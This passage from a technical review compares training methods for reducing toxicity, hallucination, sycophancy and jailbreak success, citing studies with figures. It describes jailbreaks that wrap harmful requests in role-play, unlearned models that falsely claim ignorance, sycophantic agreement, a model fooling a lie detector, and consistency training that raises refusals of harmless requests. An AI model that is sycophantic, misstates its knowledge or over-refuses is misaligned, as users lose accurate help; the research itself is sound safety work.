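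In the revised account, DPO slightly changes the activity of nearly every neuron. Just over half of these changes reduce toxicity, and the rest increase it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Neurons that pointed toward toxicity became less active, and those that pointed away became more active. Copying the changes in all four groups into the models as they were before DPO reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and a little less in Llama and Gemma.

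Both studies conclude that the model keeps its ability to write toxic text, but they disagree about whether DPO suppresses toxicity through a few neurons or nearly all of them. Neither result shows that toxicity is unusually easy to learn, because DPO penalises movement away from the frozen copy and would probably keep the weight changes small for any target. Yang and colleagues expect to find the same four groups in a model trained on pairs of factual and false statements, but they did not test one.

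### Building factuality pairs from checked claims

Labels for factual pairs cost much more. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. They therefore automated the process:

1. The model writes several responses to one prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
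2. GPT-3.5 splits each response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A small model trained for fact-checking looks up each claim in Wikipedia. The response's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. For every two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred one.

They also tried a version that uses no outside facts. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. This relies on the theory that models tend to answer more consistently when they are right.

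DPO with Wikipedia-based labels raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies to 89.5%, from 70.1% for a version trained only to imitate sample responses, closing 65% of the gap to 100%. On questions about medical conditions, the share rose from 63.5% to 78.3%, closing 41% of the gap. Human raters confirmed the gains on Llama 1, judging 58.2% of the claims in its biographies correct before DPO and 84.6% after.

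DPO achieved about the same share of the possible improvement in factual accuracy on held-out people and illnesses as it did in toxicity in the neuron studies. The comparison is rough because the models and metrics differ, but it is evidence against the idea that preference tuning can't teach a target whose label depends on outside facts.

The training also changed style, although nobody had asked for plainer prose. GPT-4 rated the Llama 1 responses as less conversational than before in 77.5% of 40 cases and the Llama 2 responses in 65.6% of 32 cases. Claims are probably easier to verify when a response contains no storytelling, so style became one of the correlates the model could learn from.

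DPO also compares whole responses, so when a long preferred response, such as a biography, contains false sentences, DPO raises their likelihood too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response. *FLAME* (2024) argues that a single reward score can under-represent factuality, so it builds ordinary preference pairs for all instructions and separate factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts. Harmlessness training sometimes needs a similar separation, but a toxicity classifier can score a sentence without checking it against outside sources.

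### Factuality gains shrink outside the training topic

Tian and colleagues tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, asked what happens on other kinds. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each and tested them on biographies, on open-ended requests for information, on questions with a false premise and on short factual questions. These are the percentage scores before and after DPO:

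| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (as in training) | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended information | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| False premises | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

For Llama 3, DPO achieved 41% of the possible improvement on biographies but only 10% on open-ended requests, and it worsened the other two scores. Four related algorithms also gave mixed results. The paper reports a largest drop of 8.47%, but that figure matches a fall in one algorithm's average across the four tests. The same algorithm's score on false premises fell by almost 36 points.

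Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training hardly changed how the model behaves on unfamiliar requests. To check, they counted the words in the trained model's replies that the original model would have ranked lower. Such words were about a third as common in replies to open-ended requests as in biographies. This reasonably explains the small gains on open-ended requests, where they measured it, but not the false-premise results. Llama 3 lost 27 points there and Llama 2 gained 13, so the models' behaviour clearly changed.

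As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama 2's scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, and its score on short factual questions fell sharply. Using pairs with a bigger gap in accuracy between the two responses didn't reliably improve results.

Toxicity training transferred better across a similar gap between training and test data. The neuron studies trained models on Wikipedia sentences and tested them on web text chosen to provoke toxicity, yet DPO closed 51% of the headroom on Llama-3.1-8B. The closest comparison for factual accuracy is the 10% that Llama 3 8B gained on open-ended requests. The size of the difference is uncertain because the toxicity study had nine times as many pairs and started from a model with no chat training. Its direction is what the surface-form hypothesis predicts, since insults look much the same on any topic, while learning where an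 actor was born doesn't help a model answer questions about the Panama Canal.

Yuan and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding about 2,000 pairs that each tested a single claim. This raised Llama 3's average after DPO from 72.6 to 76.2, still below the 78.2 it scored before DPO.

### Correcting general preference data

A developer can also correct a broad dataset instead of building a narrow one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) observe that people often prefer a fluent, confident falsehood. Asked for the capital of Australia, they may choose an elaborate reply that names Sydney over the plain answer "Canberra", and ordinary DPO would then train the model to say Sydney.

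Their method, F-DPO, labels each response as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if both responses have the same label, in which case the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. The main experiments use a very large margin, $\lambda=100$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weighting factor in ordinary DPO has dropped to 0.007 by the time $m$ reaches 50, so the model learns little more from that pair. Under F-DPO, the factor at $m=50$ is still 0.993 for pairs with $\Delta h=1$, so the model keeps learning from them.

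The training set had 45,000 pairs, some from an existing general collection and some with errors that a language model had inserted on purpose. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels and later scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored below 5, which the researchers count as hallucinated:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
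|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models, which fits the harm Li and colleagues found from general preference data. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model and better than the original model in every case except Gemma-2-2B, although the F-DPO paper describes the improvement as consistent.

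The labels also reflect refusal, because the collection includes harmful requests and the judge treated refusing them as factual. When a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO mostly restated the request enthusiastically and scored 1 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declined and scored 9. Chaduvula and colleagues take this as a sign that factual grounding and safety support each other. A simpler explanation is that the judge conflated the two, in which case some of the measured gain in factuality is a gain in refusal. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample, but using the same model to label and score still favours any method that learns the judge's scoring patterns.

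Results on outside tests are more modest. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of four models and raised that of three, compared with no training. Most of the rates started under 5%, so there was little room to improve. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, which is 17% of the possible gain, while ordinary DPO lowered it from 50.0% to 47.2%.

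The same test helps explain the damage from supervised fine-tuning described earlier. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on preferred responses alone cut its score from 50.0% to 37.1%. Training only on factually correct responses still cut it to 39.3%, so false statements in the training responses can't be the main reason that supervised fine-tuning lowers this score. Chaduvula and colleagues suspect that this training teaches the model to write elaborate answers with unnecessary detail.

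### Reinforcement learning for factuality

Recent work has moved from fixed preference pairs to reinforcement learning, which needs a scorer that is both fast and hard to exploit. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that large models can make more false statements in their reasoning when the reward covers only the final answer. The paper's remedy is to score the factuality of each reasoning step and adjust the reward for individual tokens accordingly.

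A model scored only on factuality can get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore combines the share of correct claims with the amount of detail and the relevance of the answer. Without the relevance score, the model could add detail by padding its answer with true statements about something else.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage and correctness, but it measures coverage against a checklist of facts that the base model has already stated correctly. Preparing the checklist in advance avoids a slow web search for every response during training. Limiting it to those facts also avoids pushing the model to state facts that the base model never got right.

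### Whether the model must already know the fact

DPO can teach a model a new fact if a preference pair contains it. It is harder to determine whether factuality tuning improves answers on topics that were not in the tuning data, where any improvement has to draw on what the model already knows.

Tian and colleagues trained models on biographies of 296 people and tested them on biographies of 59 others. After training with Wikipedia-based labels, Llama 2's biographies of the new people averaged 17.1 correct claims, up from 12.2, and 2.0 incorrect ones, down from 5.2. No training pair was about these people, so nearly all of the extra correct claims must have come from knowledge the model had but hadn't been using.

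The version with consistency-based labels used no outside facts and worked mostly by making the model say less. Llama 1's incorrect claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 2.9, but its correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. On medical questions, Llama 1's share of correct claims barely changed, rising from 63.0% to 64.2%, possibly because the model's consistency predicted accuracy less well in medicine.

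Yuan and colleagues built the same idea into their single-claim pairs. They asked the model several times whether each claim was true and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, on the theory that training helps most with facts a model half knows. Their results are compatible with that theory but don't test it, since the comparison set also contained only half-known facts. Chaduvula and colleagues similarly argue that larger models gain more from F-DPO because they have more knowledge to draw out, but their results support this inconsistently. F-DPO removed 31% of hallucinations in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but only 6% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

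Whether factuality training affects honesty also depends on what the model knows. If a preference pair rewards a true statement that the model has no grounds to believe, it trains the model to assert a guess. Labels based on consistency avoid this, and they resemble the definition of belief in the MASK benchmark, which also looks for answers that a model gives repeatedly. But if a model consistently says that coughing can help stop a heart attack, training on these labels will reward the false claim. A lie detector could in principle label honesty more directly, although a model might learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest.

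## Contrastive fine-tuning and unlearning from bad examples

Preference tuning needs a better response to pair with each bad one. Better responses are expensive to write, while developers can collect bad ones cheaply from user reports or from testers who try to make the model misbehave. Several methods therefore train mostly on the bad examples. Some lower the probability of each bad token, some train a module to misbehave and then subtract its weights, and some reverse the ordinary training updates.

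A bad example shows a model what to avoid but not what to write instead. As with DPO, this matters more for correcting a false birthplace than for removing an insult, because almost every other city would also be wrong.

### One contrastive loss for toxicity and contradiction

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, used one loss on two problems: toxic replies, and replies that contradict what the speaker said earlier in the conversation. They fine-tuned the same 400-million-parameter dialogue model for each. Good replies get the usual training, which makes them more likely. For each token of a bad reply, the program samples an alternative from the model's own top five other predictions and computes

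$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+e^{\,s^- -\,s^+}\right)$$

Here $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token and $s^+$ is its score for the alternative. The loss is 2.13 if the bad token scores 2 points higher than the alternative and 0.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore pushes the bad token's score below those of the alternatives, and nobody has to write a better reply. In a second round, a classifier labels the trained model's new replies as good or bad, and training repeats with those replies added to the data.

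| Replies that pass | Before | One round | Two rounds | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 59.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Not contradictory | 79.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 83% |

The classifier that scored the toxicity test also labelled replies during training, which could have inflated the result. But when Adolphs and colleagues used Perspective to score the test instead, the share of safe replies still rose from 77.2% to 99.9%.

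Contradiction is a surface-form target here because a reader can spot it from the conversation alone, although people often group it with truthfulness. The similar results match the surface-form hypothesis's prediction, but they don't test factual accuracy or honesty.

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. In one test conversation, a speaker was looking forward to gambling in Las Vegas. Continuing as that speaker, the untrained model wrote that it doesn't really gamble much. The trained model instead wrote "That's a good way to look at it!" and asked about hobbies.

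The loss would probably work less well on facts, because the model supplies the alternatives. If training penalizes "Boston" as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the model's next best guesses may be New York and Chicago, which are also wrong, and training would raise their probability relative to Boston's.

### Subtracting an anti-expert

Researchers can treat the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights as a vector to add or subtract. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers have subtracted such vectors to suppress toxic or biased text. It also warns that subtracting one task's vector can damage performance on a similar task. A module trained on toxic replies learns both to be toxic and to write grammatical replies to instructions, and plain subtraction removes some of each ability.

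Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), a method from Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tries to remove only the bad part. It has four steps:

1. Train an expert module on ordinary instructions and good answers. The modules use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small matrix to add to them. In LLaMA-7B, the trainable part is only 0.124% of the parameters.
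2. Train an anti-expert module of the same shape on bad answers.
3. Take each row of the expert's matrix, $v^+$, with the matching row of the anti-expert's, $v^-$. Scale both to length one and add them to find the direction they share, then remove the part of $v^-$ that lies along it.
4. Subtract what remains from the expert, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

With hats for vectors of length one, steps 3 and 4 are

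$$u=\frac{\hat v^+ + \hat v^-}{|\hat v^+ + \hat v^-|},\qquad \text{Ext}(v^-)=v^- -(v^-\!\cdot u)\,u,\qquad v'=v^+-\lambda\,\text{Ext}(v^-)$$

(The paper prints the projection as a plain dot product, which would give a number instead of a vector, but its algorithm makes the intended step clear.)

Suppose $v^+=(4,3)$ and $v^-=(4,-3)$. The shared direction is $(1,0)$, so the shared part of the anti-expert is $(4,0)$ and the remainder is $(0,-3)$. At $\lambda=1$, Ext-Sub gives $(4,6)$, while plain subtraction gives $(0,6)$, setting the first coordinate, which both modules had learned, to zero.

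The method can't single out toxicity or falsehood, because it moves the expert further from the anti-expert wherever the two already differ. Hu and colleagues produced the false answers by telling ChatGPT to act as a "Lie generator" and change facts slightly. GPT-4 had written the expert's answers, so some of the difference between the modules may come from the two chatbots' writing styles. For the toxic anti-expert, they used real online comments for which ChatGPT had invented matching instructions.

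### How the two subtractions compare

Using LLaMA-7B, an expert trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and a strength of 2.0, Ext-Sub cut toxic responses from 12.5% to 6.0% and raised true answers on TruthfulQA from 31.3% to 34.6%. That closes 52% of the headroom for toxicity and 5% for truthfulness. The same pattern appeared in three other set-ups, shown here with accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the measure available for all four:

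| Set-up | Toxic responses | Headroom closed | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 12.5% → 6.0% | 52% | 33.3% → 36.0% | 4% |
| LLaMA-7B, WizardLM data | 14.5% → 10.5% | 28% | 31.3% → 32.2% | 1% |
| LLaMA-7B, another module type | 13.5% → 10.0% | 26% | 31.7% → 34.1% | 4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 15.0% → 11.5% | 23% | 30.7% → 30.6% | 0% |

The toxicity test has only 200 prompts, half of them toxic, so a fall from 12.5% to 6.0% is a fall from 25 toxic responses to 12. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the share of headroom closed is 7% to 97%. The same interval for truthfulness, which was tested on about 800 questions, is −2% to 11%. The two intervals barely overlap, and the four set-ups agree, although the set-ups are not fully independent because they reuse the same test prompts.

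Hu and colleagues also reported the best strength they found for each model. They apparently chose it using the test results, which tends to inflate gains. At a strength of 1.0 for both targets, the shares in the first set-up are 28% and 3%.

Detoxify, a classifier, scored toxicity, while ChatGPT scored truthfulness by comparing the TruthfulQA answers with reference answers. ChatGPT's leniency or strictness can't explain the gap, because the multiple-choice test has no judge and gives nearly the same share. The model also didn't become more truthful by declining to answer, since answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.2% to 34.4%.

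The anti-experts also learned from different data, so one could have learned its bad behavior more thoroughly than the other. If anything, the untruthful module did. It gave true answers only 8.1% of the time, compared with the expert's 31.3%, while the toxic module gave toxic responses 49.0% of the time. LLaMA evidently learned to answer falsely with ease, but subtracting that skill improved truthfulness only a little.

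The most likely reason is that a model can produce false answers with a single habit, such as changing a detail, but no single opposite habit produces the right detail. Subtraction also adds no facts. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the LLaMA expert chose the tortoise. With Ext-Sub at a strength of 0.6, it answered that the tortoise is slower. At 1.0, its answer began with how the outcome depends on terrain and weather, then stated that hares are generally faster. Some of the improvement may therefore be hedging.

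Hu and colleagues also subtracted both anti-experts from one model, at a strength of 1.0. Toxic responses fell to 7.0% when they subtracted the lies first (closing 44% of the headroom) and to 5.0% when they subtracted toxicity first (closing 60%). Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose to 35.5% in both orders, closing 3% of the headroom. They conclude that the order matters, especially for toxicity, but the difference is four responses out of 200, and with the WizardLM data subtracting the lies first did slightly better.

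Contrastive weight steering, a related method from 2025, fine-tunes two copies of a model toward opposite behaviours and uses the difference between their weights as a steering direction. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied it to refusal, training one copy to refuse and the other to comply. When the methods' strengths were set to give similar refusal rates on harmful requests, weight steering almost always refused more harmless requests than the paper's own method, which changes only selected parts of the network. The difference between the two copies can thus contain more than the property a developer wanted, even when the target is refusal. The comparison didn't include truthfulness.

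### Gradient ascent on harmful and false answers

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on an example instead of lowering it, which makes the example less likely. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied one version of this to harmful answers and to hallucinations. The training loss, written in words, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\epsilon_1 L(\text{bad answer})+\epsilon_2 L(\text{unrelated answer})+\epsilon_3\,\text{KL}(\text{original model}\,\|\,\text{new model})$$

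The first term makes the model less likely to give the bad answer. The optional second term trains it to respond to the same prompt with unrelated text. The third measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have drifted from the original model's. Without a term like this, the model can lose the ability to answer anything.

The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of unsafe questions and answers, and the hallucinations came from HaluEval, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. For Llama 2 7B without the optional term, the rates of bad answers were:

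| Target | Prompts used in training | Headroom closed | Unseen prompts | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 54% → 2% | 96% | 51.5% → 1% | 98% |
| Hallucinated answers | 49.5% → 13% | 74% | 45.5% → 8.5% | 81% |

The ordering was the same in two smaller OPT models. At face value, gradient ascent looks far better for truthfulness than Ext-Sub. Yao and colleagues conclude only that hallucination is the harder of the two tasks.

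But the unlearned model had mostly stopped answering. On unseen HaluEval questions, only 1.2% of its output tokens were distinct, and Yao and colleagues label such text as mostly one repeated character. Their test counts an answer as hallucinated if it is at least 10% more similar to the known wrong answer than to the right one. A repeated character resembles neither, so the test usually doesn't count it as hallucinated. Some of the 8.5% still counted as hallucinated may also be repeated characters that happened to score closer to the wrong answer. If so, the gap between the two targets is partly noise in the metric.

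Nonsense also passes the harmfulness test, and this is a real but crude success, because harmlessness only requires that the model not help. Someone who asks for help hiding a body and gets a blank reply has received no help. A blank reply to a factual question is truthful but uninformative, like "No comment". It also falls short of honesty, because it doesn't tell the user whether the model knows the answer.

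Yao and colleagues assume that a developer with no good examples can only hope to stop the bad answers, and they argue that no answer is better than a wrong one. They explain that the model can succeed on questions it hasn't seen because it only has to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered. HaluEval's questions are deliberately misleading, while the ordinary questions in training came from TruthfulQA, so the model could tell them apart by type.

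That shortcut is close to the desired behaviour for harmlessness, where the model should recognise a kind of request and decline it. It fails for factual accuracy because misleading questions usually have correct answers. Requests that should be refused can also often be identified from the prompt, whereas the facts the model has wrong seldom can.

Harmlessness also has a simple remedy for the nonsense output. On OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues replaced the unrelated text in the second term with "I can't assist it." The model then gave harmful responses to 1% of training prompts and 3% of unseen ones, the same rates as with plain gradient ascent. The same refusal is an acceptable response to thousands of harmful requests, whereas factual questions need different answers.

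Unlearning also suits only some hallucinations. Training can weaken a false association that a model has learned, but if the model never learned the fact, there is nothing to remove. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) locates unsupported statements and edits the parts of the network that produced them, but acknowledges that missing knowledge may need correction instead. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) warns that aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it replace old hallucinations with new ones. It also notes that most work on unlearning hallucinations has concerned models that handle images as well as text.

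### Whether an unlearned model is honest

A developer who removes dangerous or private knowledge from a model must decide what the model should say instead. One option is to train it on false replacements, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", an example from *LUNE* (2025). *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that this approach substantially raised hallucination on unrelated HaluEval questions, while gradient ascent barely changed it. *BLADE* (2026) argues for gibberish because a plausible wrong answer may mislead the user, whereas gibberish makes the gap obvious. Software could then convert the gibberish into "I don't know".

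That conversion is honest only if the model has lost the knowledge. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods in *Unlearners Can Lie*, using questions about hazardous biology and mainly the model Zephyr-7B. They wanted a model to forget the material, say it had forgotten when asked, and keep giving that answer.

The models trained with gradient-ascent methods learned to prefer the position of option E in multiple-choice questions, regardless of its content. They chose it often when it read "I don't know", and just as often when Gu and colleagues replaced those words with "I like the weather in California". After training with one of these methods, negative preference optimization (NPO), a second model (Qwen3 8B in the text, LLaMA-3-8B in the table's caption) chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the weather sentence 71.1% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the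 options for Zephyr, its rates fell to 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. NPO also cut the number of general-knowledge questions Zephyr answered correctly from 1,591 to 53.

Training on refusals had the opposite fault. It raised the second model's refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, but the model retained the hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. Only about a third of the refusals persisted after a follow-up question.

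Whether this is dishonest, as Gu and colleagues treat it, depends on the wording. Their refusal training included replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A model that knows the answer can honestly give that reply, because it doesn't deny having the information, but it would be lying if it said "I don't know." Both replies are equally harmless, and the study's refusal rate counts both, so the rate can't separate honest refusals from false claims of ignorance.

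Their own method, ReVa, starts from a model already trained with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. ReVa then trains the activations on that text to resemble the ones the model had when admitting ignorance on 20 unanswerable questions. With RMU alone, Zephyr refused only 1.4% of the hazardous questions and often made up answers to the rest. After ReVa, it refused 60.9% of them, and it refused 45.4% both at first and after a follow-up. Adding ordinary refusal training to RMU instead gave 63.4% and 26.2%. In a longer test of ReVa, the refusal rate fell from 64.0% to 25.5% over five rounds.

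With ReVa, multiple-choice accuracy was 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that ordinary questioning can't retrieve most of the knowledge. The follow-up question, whether the model is really sure it doesn't know, provides weaker evidence. "Yes" counts as consistent, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would do well. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied ReVa directly, Zephyr refused only about 2% of the questions and kept its accuracy of almost 65%.

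In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) also separate forgetting from admitting ignorance, using models that process images and text. One part of their training lowers the probability of the words that give the answer, such as a person's name, and another trains the model to respond that the information is unavailable. They call the goal "honest ignorance" and say a model shouldn't rank the correct answer last, because that would show it can still identify the answer.

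By that standard, their own result is hard to interpret. On Qwen3-VL-4B, forced-choice accuracy about the forgotten people fell from 49.2% to 1.7%, far below chance. Either the test marked refusals as wrong, or the model recognised the right answer and avoided it. In the second case, someone could recover the forgotten fact by looking for the option the model never picks. On the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell to 5.0% on questions about the forgotten people but only to 40.0% on a separate test of the same forgetting, which means much of the knowledge was still accessible.

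## Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Many failures depend on something added to the prompt. A model may answer a plain question correctly but agree with a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which is a form of sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the user wraps the same request in a role-play. Consistency training uses the model's acceptable reply to the plain prompt as the target when training it on the altered prompt, so a developer needs neither bad examples nor checked facts.

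Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested consistency training on five models, separately against sycophancy and jailbreaks (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). They used the same methods and models for both, which makes the comparison unusually close, although the training data had to differ.

### Matching outputs or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to give the same output whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. In an example from a blog post by Irpan, Turner and colleagues, the model first answers the clean prompt "What is 2+2?" Ordinary fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt, which adds that a math expert usually answers 5. The method comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), where training against one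 kind of misleading cue also reduced the effect of eight others. BCT doesn't require correct answers, but it does need a version of the prompt without the cue, which doesn't always exist. For example, the options in a multiple-choice question always appear in some order, so a cue that comes from their order can't be removed.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the activations while the model reads the prompt:

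$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{clean})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically. In the example, ACT moves the activations on "What is 2+2?" toward the values they would have had without the remark about the expert, and it does not train on any reply.

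To check that matching activations could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

### The same methods on both targets

The sycophancy training set consisted of multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The test measured how often the model picked the suggested wrong answer on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

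For jailbreaks, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They tested the trained models on about 3,100 jailbreak attempts from two benchmarks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on 191 harmless requests that look harmful.

They also trained each model with DPO, using its reply to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its reply to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. The table gives failure rates in percent, so lower is better. Each jailbreak figure is the average of the two benchmarks.

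| Target and model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy:** Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| **Jailbreaks:** Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 7.6 |
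| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 27.0 | 57.8 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 14.7 | 47.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 5.7 | 38.1 | 5.8 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT stopped more jailbreaks on every model. On ClearHarm, it cut Gemini's attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Gemini answered 93.8% of them before training, 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT.

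DPO's ranking depended on whether the target was sycophancy or jailbreaks. It was the best method against sycophancy on the smallest model but the worst on Gemini, where it nearly doubled the failure rate. It ranked first or second against jailbreaks on every model, although models trained with it always answered fewer harmless requests than those trained with BCT.

The training data may explain DPO's poor result on Gemini. The researchers filtered the jailbreak data so that every pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful reply, but the paper doesn't describe a filter to remove sycophancy questions on which the cue had no effect. Gemini already resisted the cue 86% of the time in the test, so the two replies in most of its training pairs probably gave the same answer. DPO would then have learned from incidental differences between the replies.

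BCT closed 61–90% of the gap to a perfect score on jailbreaks and 23–36% on sycophancy. The sycophancy test understates progress, because a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes pick the suggested option by chance. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of plain MMLU questions wrong. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will match the suggestion 13% of the time without being influenced, so the best possible score is about 87%, close to the 86% from copying activations. With this correction, BCT closed 30–45% of the gap on sycophancy, still well below its result on jailbreaks.

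ACT, by contrast, closed more of the headroom on sycophancy than on jailbreaks for both Gemma 3 models, even without the correction. The study therefore doesn't establish that either target is easier in general.

Another baseline, fine-tuning on replies from older models, shows a practical difference between sycophancy and jailbreaks. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers to the sycophancy questions cut its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%. For jailbreaks, training Gemma 3 4B on replies from Gemma 2 worked better than BCT, reducing the average attack success rate to 11.3%. An older model's refusals are usually still good, but its answers may be wrong. However, GPT-3.5 was also much further behind Gemini than Gemma 2 was behind Gemma 3, which may explain some of the difference.

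### Explanations for BCT's advantage on jailbreaks

One explanation is that refusal is an output habit. Refusals begin in similar ways whatever the request, so BCT can reduce the loss on many examples by teaching one opening. In the sycophancy data, the correct option changes from question to question. After BCT, Gemini tended to refuse directly, whereas after ACT it more often stayed in the role-play without giving useful help. BCT's larger effect on harmless requests is also consistent with this explanation, since a habit of refusing can easily extend to requests the model should answer.

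The position of the added text may also matter. ACT can match activations across the whole question when a suggestion comes before it, but when a jailbreak adds text at the end, the original and altered prompts share almost no tokens there. Even so, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found that about six shared tokens were enough. They trained five reasoning models on roughly 100 jailbreak pairs each, and ACT cut attack success to 4% or less on four of them. ACT was also generally more robust than BCT against an attacker trained on the defended model. BCT may have been at a disadvantage because it has to train these models to imitate long passages of reasoning.

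The amount of data is a weak explanation. BCT and ACT used the same jailbreak examples in the DeepMind study, and Shah and colleagues' results suggest that ACT doesn't need more. More data also doesn't make sycophancy as easy to fix as jailbreaks. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used 14,222 pairs against sycophancy and 100 harmful requests against jailbreaks. BCT reduced the cue's effect on answers by 36–72% and the number of successful jailbreaks on a fixed test set by 89–100%. But one model scored below 10% on all three capability tests after the jailbreak training, so some of that success came from damaging the model.

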